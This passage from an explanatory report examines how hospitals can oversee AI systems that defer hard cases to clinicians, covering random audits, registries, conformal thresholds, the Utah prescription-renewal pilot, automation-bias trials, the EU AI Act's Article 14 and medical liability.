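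If the programme in the example audited 5% of its closed examinations, or 3,000 a year, it would need more than five years to collect 16,000 audits, even with perfect readers. It could collect them in about 14 weeks by auditing every closed examination, but that would cancel the saving in work.

A programme can at least measure how much its auditors miss by mixing images with known cancers into the radiologists' ordinary work, as Evans and colleagues did. It could also leave the audited images unmarked, so the radiologists do not know the AI has already cleared them.

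### What can be learned at the threshold

A hospital also needs to know whether deferring cases improves its decisions. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a question of cause and effect. Each case has two potential outcomes. T(1) is 1 if the person would decide the case correctly and 0 if not, and T(0) is defined the same way for the model. The effect of deferring the case is T(1) − T(0).

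Usually either a person or the model decides a case, so we don't know what the other would have decided. But if the hospital can also run the model on the deferred cases, it has both answers for them. The average effect of deferring these cases is then the share that people got right minus the share that the model would have got right. Multiplying this difference by the share of all cases that were deferred gives the whole system's gain in accuracy over the model alone.

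Palomba and colleagues applied the method to seven deferral systems and five datasets. On everyday photographs, at 90% coverage, people were 26.5 percentage points more accurate than the model on the deferred cases, and deferring those cases raised overall accuracy by about 2.7 points. Across all the photographs, people were only 1.9 points more accurate, so the router was good at selecting which cases to defer. On galaxy images, at coverages below 70%, people were less accurate on the deferred cases than the model would have been.

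The average can hide differences between groups. On chest X-rays, at 80% coverage, deferral raised accuracy by 26.2 points for the deferred men. The effect for women was smaller and not statistically significant. Palomba and colleagues conclude that deferral benefited men and not women, but a non-significant result does not show that there was no benefit. The difference is still a good reason to check each group separately.

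When the hospital has only the answer of whoever decided each case, it can compare cases just below and just above the threshold, a method economists call regression discontinuity. Suppose the router defers every case with a deferral score of 0.60 or more. Cases that score 0.59 and 0.61 should be nearly alike, but the model decides the first and a person decides the second. If the model is right on 92% of the cases just below the threshold and people are right on 88% of those just above it, deferral lowers accuracy there by about four percentage points, and the hospital should raise the threshold to defer fewer cases. If the two accuracies are equal, the threshold is probably about right.

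This comparison assumes that no other factor makes the model's or the person's accuracy jump at the threshold. Data can disprove that assumption but can't prove it. The method also needs many cases near the threshold, and most estimates on real datasets were too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

For a screening programme, the greater difficulty is that the method requires the true answer for cases on both sides of the threshold. The test datasets included these answers, but a clinic doesn't have them for the cases the AI closes. Radiologists could read a sample of the images just below the threshold to help the programme decide where to set it. This would reveal little about the AI's confident errors, which lie far from the threshold. A random audit covers the whole range of scores and works as a small randomised trial of deferring cases the AI would otherwise keep.

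The framework also assumes that deferring one case does not affect the result of another. Pesenti and colleagues' galaxy-sorting experiment gives some reason to doubt this, since people's accuracy depended on the mix of images they received. Palomba and colleagues leave such effects on human behaviour to future work.

### Registries, second models and guarantees

The programme can do part of an audit's job without extra reading by using a cancer registry to link each closed examination to later diagnoses and counting the interval cancers. This covers all the closed cases instead of a sample, and it includes cancers that an auditor would have missed. Suppose that 60 of the 60,000 women with closed examinations would normally develop an interval cancer, and that 20 of the 30 additional missed cancers cause symptoms before the next screen. A rise from 60 to 80 in one year's group of women is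 unlikely to be chance. But the programme would have to wait two or three years for the figure, while the AI went on missing cancers. Some interval cancers are also new tumours, so someone still has to re-read the old images to find out which ones the AI missed.

Error reports from doctors or patients are a poor substitute for a registry. Nash and colleagues expect them to be insufficient because people report few of the problems that medical devices cause.

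A second AI can check every case the first has closed at once and pass the suspicious ones to a radiologist. Yao and Chae discuss a French study that used an AI in a similar way, to look for missed cancers in mammograms already classified as normal or benign. Suppose the second AI flags 5% of the 60,000 closed examinations and these include half of the 60 missed cancers. Radiologists would then read 3,000 examinations containing 30 cancers, whereas a random audit of the same size would contain about three.

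That makes a second model much better than an audit at helping individual patients. It can't replace the audit, because the number of cancers it flags does not show how many both models missed. Models may also make the same errors. In the chest X-ray study by Alur and colleagues, for example, all eight models wrongly reported a collapsed lung in the same 42 patients. Two models that learned from similar images could both fail when a hospital changes its scanners.

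Conformal methods set the router's threshold so that its error rate has a mathematically guaranteed upper limit. Suppose the programme allows the AI to close no more than 3% of cancers, and it has 400 past cancers that were not in the training data. It ranks them by the AI's score and places the threshold at the twelfth-lowest score, so 11 of them fall below it. If the next cancer comes from the same population, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the ranking, so its chance of falling below the threshold is at most 12/401, just under 3%.

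This is a sound way to choose a starting threshold, but the guarantee is an average, so the AI could still miss far more than 3% of cancers in some groups, such as women with dense breasts. The guarantee also covers only the kind of cancer that someone found in the past, and it no longer holds if new scanners change the scores. Doku notes that newer conformal methods can adapt to such changes. Many of them use recent outcomes, which the programme lacks for closed cases. He also points out that moving the threshold does not help if the score no longer tracks the real source of error.

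### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reports

Oxipit, the maker of ChestLink, obtained the first European CE mark for software that reports chest X-rays without abnormalities on its own. British hospitals could not legally use it that way when Nash and colleagues wrote in April 2026, because a human operator has to sign off each report. They propose several safeguards for a future British service:

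- Radiologists would re-read a random selection of the X-rays that the AI had called normal.
- Hospitals would track accuracy separately for different groups of patients and clinical settings.
- The treating clinician could ask a radiologist to review any X-ray.
- Local and national systems would collect reports of harm and look for patterns in the AI's errors.

These are recommendations for Britain, not conditions of Oxipit's certificate, and they do not specify how many X-rays to re-read. Re-reading normal X-rays would also keep radiologists in practice at recognising them, which Nash and colleagues consider important for both specialists and trainees.

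Nash and colleagues give no error rate for ChestLink, but they report that AI systems in studies of autonomous reporting found more than 99% of abnormal X-rays and cleared between 28% and 67% of normal ones. How often a "normal" report is wrong also depends on how many patients are ill. If half of 1,000 X-rays are abnormal and the AI finds 99% of them, it clears five abnormal X-rays along with 140 to 335 normal ones, so between 1.5% and 3.4% of its "normal" reports are wrong. If only a tenth of the X-rays are abnormal, the share falls to between 0.2% and 0.4%. Many of the missed abnormalities would be minor, but a hospital can't assume that another hospital's error rate will apply to its own patients.

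*Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Pulmonary Abnormalities* reports results for ChestEye, another Oxipit product, on past X-rays from 1,470 patients. ChestEye classified 1,089 X-rays as having no heart or lung findings, but 93 of these (8.5%) did have findings. Those 93 were 35% of all the X-rays with findings, which would be far too many for a system that worked alone. The result is only weak evidence about ChestLink. A hospital needs figures for the product and threshold it intends to use.

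### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing a deferral system outside medical imaging. State and federal laws do not technically allow an AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the Food and Drug Administration signalled it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic began the pilot in January 2026. Its AI checks the patient's identity and existing prescription, asks about symptoms, side effects and other medicines, and then either approves a renewal for up to 90 days or refers the case to a physician. It can't start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled drugs.

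The contract, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), sets out how physicians review the AI's decisions:

| Stage | Physician review |
|---|---|
| First 250 patients | every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Next 1,000 patients | every decision, afterwards |
| From then on | 5–10% of renewals each month |

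The AI must refer a case if it is too complex, the information conflicts or the answers suggest a complication. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can refer any renewal to one. Doctronic must send the state monthly figures on approvals, refusals and agreement with physicians, and report any complaint or harm it learns of. A language model also reviews every interaction, but it may not be very independent of the AI it checks because it is part of Doctronic's own monitoring system.

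The contract requires few reviews for finding rare errors. If physicians found nothing wrong in the first 250 cases, the error rate could still be as high as 1.2%. After 1,250 clean reviews, it could be as high as 0.24%. The approved list contains 192 medicines in nine classes, so 250 patients would provide an average of only 28 reviews per class. If those 28 reviews found no errors, the error rate for that class could still be about 10%. Medical Economics (2026) reports a stricter rule, under which physicians review the first 250 decisions in each drug class, which would lower the bound for each class to 1.2% if they found no errors.

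The final stage would add evidence slowly. The pilot received 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). If requests kept arriving at that rate, reviewing 5–10% of them would mean about 13 to 26 reviews a month. If a year of reviews found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would still be between 1% and 2%.

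The first results cover five months in which a physician still had to approve every renewal, so coverage was zero. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that one reviewing physician agreed with 91% of these recommendations, and at least one of two reviewers agreed with 97%. The 91% is a better guide to what a single reviewer would decide, because the 97% includes cases where only one of the two agreed. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the reviewer wanted more information in the other 9%. That is much less serious than a harmful renewal. Slides from the State of Utah add that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other.

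The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the American College of Physicians objected that agreement rates alone do not show that the tool is safe to use independently. If a patient forgets to mention a new symptom, a physician who reviews only the AI's record of the conversation will miss it too. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) was also concerned that patients who keep renewing a medicine without an assessment may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. It asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately.

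The state kept the pilot running. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. It also reported that Doctronic's own analyses rated none of the disagreements between the AI and the physicians above "minor-to-moderate risk". The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) reasonably argues that ordinary renewals often receive little individual review either, so a fair test would compare patients' health after AI renewals and after ordinary ones.

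Utah has since removed one drug from the list and begun an independent evaluation of Doctronic's data. In October 2026 it also launched more pilots, in areas such as acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, with outside evaluators from the start, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026).

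## Whether a clinician who sees only deferred cases is still a check

A radiologist who reads only deferred mammograms never sees the cases that the AI decides, so she can be a check on the AI only if her work on the deferred cases reveals something about the others. Supporters of routing think patients lose little protection, because human review of every case protects them less than people assume. Critics object that the AI should not choose which of its decisions people review.

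### The case for leaving most cases unread

Supporters point out that clinicians' attention is scarce. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the original AI is right on 99% of type A cases and 70% of type C. Checking 100 type A cases could prevent about one error at most, whereas letting the clinician decide 100 type C cases prevents 15.

They also argue that clinicians who review every case start approving answers out of habit. If 99 of every 100 answers are right, agreeing without much thought is nearly always correct. This can lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it.

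In 2025, Qazi and colleagues measured this bias in a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians had each completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

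Physicians with the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed set scored 73.3%. The difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. Only half of the cases had flawed advice, so if both groups did equally well on the other half, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice was worse than none. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians made fewer correct decisions with misleading predictions than with no AI.

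Radiologists are also susceptible. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

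| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions did not come from a real AI, and they were wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, so these percentages may not apply to practice. But the effect was large even among the most experienced readers. Requiring a radiologist to approve every AI report would not guarantee that she catches the errors in it.

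A third argument is that a less accurate reviewer can make results worse. The clinician in the example is right on 97% of type A cases. If she reviewed all 700 of them and her answer always prevailed, the system would make 21 errors on them instead of 7.

In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health policy adviser, and three co-authors applied this argument to much of medicine. Their article in the medical journal JAMA, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, covers five tasks, including diagnosis, choosing tests and prescribing. They argue that once AI is consistently better than physicians, having people correct it is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance".

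Their evidence includes a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, summarised in epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). Combining people with a model improved results when the people were better than the model and worsened them when the model was better. They also cite a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, while physicians who could consult it scored 76%, hardly more than the 74% of physicians without it.

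### How far that argument reaches

The article is weaker evidence for routing in breast screening than it might seem. Emanuel and his co-authors treat radiology as an exception where people and AI work best together, because AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists. Epocrates points out that most of their data come from written or simulated cases. Two of the four authors also have a commercial interest in autonomous care.

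In a published reply, *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji objects that better performance on separate tasks may not make patients healthier. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics in which AI support improved documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. This is a fair objection to replacing physicians on present evidence. It applies equally to claims that human review makes AI safer, which also need evidence from patients.

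Supervision can also work better than it did for Goh and colleagues. Some of the same researchers designed a more structured arrangement, and Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested it on 70 physicians in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. The physician and a customised GPT-4 each assessed a written case. The AI then listed where they agreed and disagreed, with comments on each diagnosis. Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's assessment first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from either AI-assisted group. So the AI helped the physicians a lot, and there is no clear sign that they worsened its results, though the trial was too small to rule out a modest loss.

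*Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies and concluded that the evidence supports AI only as a supervised tool. AI assistance helped readers fairly consistently, especially the less experienced ones, while AI alone did less well on subtle findings and poor images. But 18 of the studies were retrospective, and none measured patients' health. The review gives good reason to doubt that AI can replace radiologists everywhere, but it offers little evidence on whether AI can safely close the easiest cases, which is the only task a screening router gives it.

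The JAMA article is also an incomplete defense of deferral. It argues against giving the last word to someone less accurate than the AI, and if the AI is better on every case, that argument leads to full automation. Routing makes sense only while experts are still better on some cases and the router can identify them.

### What a less accurate reader can still find

The main argument against relying on deferred cases is that clinicians never see the AI's confident errors. If the predictor classifies a cancer as normal tissue with high confidence, a router that uses its confidence score will not defer the case. The radiologist may correct many of the AI's uncertain readings but never see its worst errors.

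Supporters might reply that she would be no use on those cases anyway, because the AI is more accurate than she is. This is wrong, as the type A cases show. The AI makes 7 errors in 700 and the clinician makes 21. Suppose that each case has a yes-or-no answer, that she reads all 700 without seeing the AI's answers, and that her errors are independent of the AI's. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

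700 × (0.01 × 0.97 + 0.99 × 0.03) ≈ 28 cases

The clinician is right in about 7 of the 28 cases where she and the AI disagree, and the AI is right in the other 21. Both are wrong in about 0.2 cases, so a clinician who makes three times as many errors as the AI would still find nearly all of its errors.

Her 7 good objections are mixed with 21 bad ones, and someone has to tell them apart. An arbiter who always sided with the AI would be right in 21 of the 28 disagreements, or 75%, and the system would still make 7 errors. An arbiter therefore has to be right more than 75% of the time to improve on the AI alone. One who is right in 90% of the disagreements would reduce the errors to about three. The arbiter might manage this with a further test, such as an ultrasound scan, or by studying the 28 cases for longer than anyone could study 700. In European double reading, a consensus meeting or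 an arbitrator already settles disagreements between two imperfect readers.

The 700 readings and 28 arbitrations prevent four errors, or about 180 readings per error, while the clinic in the earlier example was willing to do only 20. A hospital could reasonably decide not to have clinicians read every type A case, but it would lose a real check, even though the clinician is the less accurate reader of those cases.

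The readings can reveal a failing AI only if someone also settles the disagreements. Suppose the AI's errors on type A cases double from 7 to 14. Disagreements rise only from 28 to 34, because most of them are still the clinician's mistakes, while confirmed AI errors roughly double. A hospital that tracked only how often its radiologists disagreed with the AI could easily overlook the change.

### When both make the same mistakes

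Independent errors are the best case for human checking, but real errors probably overlap. For example, a faint tumour is hard for both the radiologist and the AI to see. In the table, the clinician always makes 21 errors in total, but she can repeat some of the AI's 7. The first row is close to what independent errors would give.

| AI errors the clinician repeats | Disagreements | AI errors she finds | Accuracy an arbiter must exceed to beat the AI alone |
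|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 7 | 28 | 7 | 75% |
| 3 of 7 | 22 | 4 | 82% |
| 6 of 7 | 16 | 1 | 94% |

As the overlap grows, the clinician finds fewer of the AI's errors, and the arbiter's task gets harder because a larger share of her objections are wrong. If she repeated all seven of the AI's errors, her readings could not reduce errors. Her average accuracy is the same in every row, so a hospital cannot use it to tell which row applies. The hospital needs her answers and the AI's on the same cases, along with correct answers established separately.

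Results from the Spanish screening trial AITIC suggest, as a rough estimate, that a single reader would find about half of the known cancers in the images the AI cleared. That count excludes tumours that both radiologists and the AI missed, so the true share is probably lower.

Showing the reader the AI's answer increases the overlap. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists were right on only 45.5% of the mammograms for which the AI's suggestion was wrong. At that rate, the clinician in the example would find about three of the seven errors.

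An AI can follow a person in the same way. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI was supposed to assess each case independently even when the physician had answered first. Its list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases when it had the physician's answer, compared with 3% when it did not. The comparison was post hoc, with only 29 cases in each group, but the difference is large. A hospital that uses a language model to review radiologists' decisions, or to settle disagreements, should probably withhold the radiologist's answer until the model has given its own.

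### If experts lose their advantage

Under the optimal rule, if the predictor improves on every kind of case and the expert does not change, cases can leave the deferral set but not enter it. The set is empty once the predictor is more accurate than the expert on every kind of case the router can distinguish. In practice, a new version can be better on average but worse for some patients, so cases can also enter the set.

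According to epocrates, the JAMA article cites two comparisons that show how far AI systems can outperform physicians. In 159 simulated consultations, Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer prescribed appropriate treatment in 90% of cases, compared with 37% for primary care physicians. ChatGPT o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of those cases. Newer models have since replaced o3, so the gap may now be wider.

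These differences are large, but some cases may still be worth deferring to physicians. The Google system failed to prescribe appropriate treatment in 10% of cases. If the physicians' errors were independent of the AI's, they would be right on 37% of those cases, or about 4% of all cases. A perfect router could then raise the system's score from 90% to about 94% by deferring them. The same calculation gives a gain of about six points for the complex diagnoses, if the physicians' subset was typical. The true gains are probably smaller, because a case the AI gets wrong is likely to be difficult for a physician too, and no real router could find exactly the right cases.

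Simulated and written cases also limit what such comparisons can show about a hospital. A physician with a real patient can examine him, see that he looks much sicker than his test results suggest, and return an hour later. A simulation contains only the information its designers put into it. The physicians in these comparisons were also generalists, whereas a deferral system would normally send its hardest cases to specialists. The comparisons suggest that AI has overtaken generalists on some tasks in test conditions, but they are much weaker evidence about which patients a hospital should still defer.

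Still, a router that minimises errors seems likely to send people fewer cases as the AI improves, and none if the AI would decide every case better. This creates a problem for oversight because the rule is based only on who would decide each case better, and gives no value to what a human reading might reveal about the AI's other decisions. A hospital that followed the rule exactly could therefore stop all human reading just when a new fault in the AI would affect every patient.

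Loss of skill could speed this up. The JAMA article warns that AI could erode physicians' abilities, and gives this as a reason to expect the gap to widen. Under the optimal rule, a clinician who loses practice and becomes less accurate receives fewer cases, which gives her even less practice. Each routing decision would be correct, but the hospital could still end up with no one able to take over if the AI failed.

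Human reading then has to be justified by the information it provides rather than by better decisions, and the hospital can get this information with few additional errors. In the earlier example, the improved AI makes 27 errors in 1,000 cases and the clinician makes 52. If the hospital sent her 20 cases at random and used her answers, it would expect about half an additional error. It could avoid that by treating her answer as a reason for a closer look instead of as the decision.

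### Readings that the router does not choose

Three proposals aim to keep most of the savings while restoring some of the check. They deal with different parts of the problem.

In a random audit, the AI has no influence over which of its decisions people examine, so its confident errors are as likely to be picked as any other case. This answers the main objection to deferral. But an audit does little for individual patients. If the clinic audited 5% of the type A cases, it would read 35 of them, with a 70% chance of finding none of the AI's errors. Audits are valuable when the results of many are combined, and for rare errors a programme needs thousands of them.

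An auditor who can see that the AI called an image normal, or that the image comes from the audit pile, may well agree with the AI too easily. Suppose she finds 82.3% of the AI's errors when she reads independently and 45.5% when she sees its answer, as the figures of Dratsch and colleagues might suggest. An audit that showed her the answers would then miss almost half of the errors that a blind audit would find, and the AI would look much safer than it is. The clinic can avoid this by mixing the audited images with the deferred ones and leaving them unmarked.

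Mixing the audited cases with the deferred ones would also keep the radiologist in practice, because she would see ordinary cases as well as difficult ones. Experiments suggest that the mix of cases can affect a radiologist's judgment, so the programme should check how she does on both kinds. If she reads the audited images before the women receive their results, her reading also serves as a check on each of those results.

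A router built separately from the predictor is meant to prevent a single fault from both causing an error and hiding it. Suppose a new scanner leaves a pattern in its images that the predictor misclassifies as healthy tissue. A router that relies on the predictor's own score does not defer those cases. A router from another developer, trained on other images, might detect that the images are unusual and defer them. Such a router could help many more patients than a random audit of the same size, because it concentrates on suspicious cases.

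But it is hard to establish that two models are independent. Developers often train on similar images, and their models can make the same errors, as the models in the chest X-ray study by Alur and colleagues did. A separate router also needs its own training cases with clinicians' readings, which are scarce, and a machine would still determine which cases people see. A programme that can fund only one safeguard on the system as a whole should prefer random, blind audits with someone to settle the disagreements. If it can also fund a separate router, the audits can measure what both models miss.

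Such readings mean the clinician can be part of a real check on the AI. From the deferred cases alone, she can learn something about how well the AI detects its own uncertainty, but very little about its confident decisions.

### What the EU AI Act requires

European law does not generally require a person to review each AI decision. The relevant rule is Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight of high-risk systems. According to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to:

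- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it safely

These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. Only remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces, have a rule about individual decisions. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Because lawmakers wrote this requirement separately, it is hard to read the general rule as requiring a person to check each decision.

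A deferral system could therefore comply with Article 14 while closing cases that nobody reads. But the overseer has a duty to monitor for unexpected performance, and a radiologist who sees only deferred cases cannot do this for the cases the system keeps. A hospital that named her as the human overseer without giving her audits or follow-up data would satisfy the requirement poorly, if at all. The power to reverse a decision is similarly limited. Someone could reopen a closed mammogram if the woman later found a lump, but without such a prompt nobody would have a reason to look.

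Article 14 does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed it. For AI in medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. For high-risk systems in areas such as employment and education, it moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cooley.

Another law firm, Taylor Wessing, says most medical AI will count as high-risk because European device law requires an outside body to assess it. However, Cooley notes that a product type lawfully on the market before the deadline is exempt from the additional duties until its design changes significantly. Vara's product received its certificate in September 2026, so it might not have to meet Article 14 as soon as the rule applies. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030, which could matter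 for publicly run screening programmes.

The duties may also change before then. The amending law lets the Commission limit particular requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection. MedTech Europe, the manufacturers' association, had wanted manufacturers to meet the AI requirements through device law alone (*AI Act deal lands*, 2026). Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) warned that an earlier proposal of this kind would have left medical AI labelled "high-risk" but without meaningful obligations.

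Lawmakers rejected that proposal, but the dispute has moved to a revision of medical device law. The European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on the revision in early December 2026, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. The German testing association TÜV-Verband warned that exemptions from the AI Act and less independent testing could create new risks for patients. Its members carry out such tests, so it has an interest in the outcome, as the manufacturers do.

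### Labels and liability

Whether a hospital may leave images unread also depends on the device's intended purpose. The AI Act defines this by the uses and conditions in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). The same model could therefore be lawful as an adviser but unlawful as the only reader. Vara's certificate covers closing normal examinations without a radiologist. Transpara's approvals did not cover this use when the Spanish trial reported its results, although the trial had tested it.

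Besides permitting or forbidding this, instructions could set out oversight measures for the hospital to carry out, which Article 14 lets a provider specify. Random audits would be an obvious candidate. An instruction to "monitor performance" would mean little unless it stated how many cases to read, who should read them and what result should stop the system.

The US Food and Drug Administration published a discussion paper in August 2026 that considers assessing devices with generative AI much as physicians are assessed, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). The comparison would suit deferral in one respect, because new physicians usually work under supervision before they work alone. But a physician's colleagues often see her patients later and may notice her mistakes, whereas perhaps nobody will look again at an examination that an AI has closed.

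Liability is less settled. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) is the most detailed analysis for England. English courts ask whether a doctor followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts, and whether that practice has a logical basis. Berz argues that a doctor does not automatically breach this standard by declining to follow an AI that is more accurate on average. The doctor might in principle be liable for failing to use a good tool, but only if an institution had validated it and the doctor had enough information to judge when to rely on it.

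This protects a radiologist who makes her own decision on a deferred case. It applies poorly to cases the AI keeps, because Berz is writing about systems whose output a professional still assesses. If an AI wrongly closes a mammogram case, no radiologist has made a decision that a court could compare with accepted practice. The hospital that chose and monitored the system and the company that made it would be more natural targets for liability. Making the radiologist formally responsible for thousands of images she never opened would give patients someone to blame but would not protect them.

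Two of Berz's other points would still matter for kept cases. She argues that courts may draw conclusions against a party that failed to preserve or disclose information within its control. A hospital with no audit records might struggle to show that it had monitored the AI properly. She also argues that if an AI is known to be less reliable for one group, doctors may have to tell patients in that group. If a programme learned that its AI missed more cancers in women with dense breasts, it might have to warn them or send their images to a radiologist.

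### What patients want

Many doctors' organisations treat human involvement as essential regardless of the accuracy figures. John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop" and that practising medicine involves more than performing a diagnostic test. That is a reasonable view of care in general, but it doesn't settle whether a physician should read every normal mammogram, which she usually does without meeting the patient.

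Patients seem to want both accuracy and a clinician. MacKenzie (2026), in *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI*, describes a study in which American adults repeatedly chose between two imaginary medical visits that used AI. The visits differed in six features, including the AI's performance, official approval and whether a clinician was present. Performance had the largest effect, and people strongly preferred an AI at least as good as a specialist. A clinician's presence made them 18.4% more likely to choose a visit.

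These two wishes can conflict if the clinician's involvement lowers accuracy. The order of preference suggests that many people would then choose the more accurate option, but the respondents were considering hypothetical visits, and people waiting for a cancer result may feel differently. Having a clinician present at a visit also differs from having one read an image in another building. Screening programmes could ask the women they invite to make a more precise choice, between a normal result that one radiologist had confirmed after seeing the AI's answer and one from the AI alone in a programme where radiologists blindly re-read a stated share of such results.
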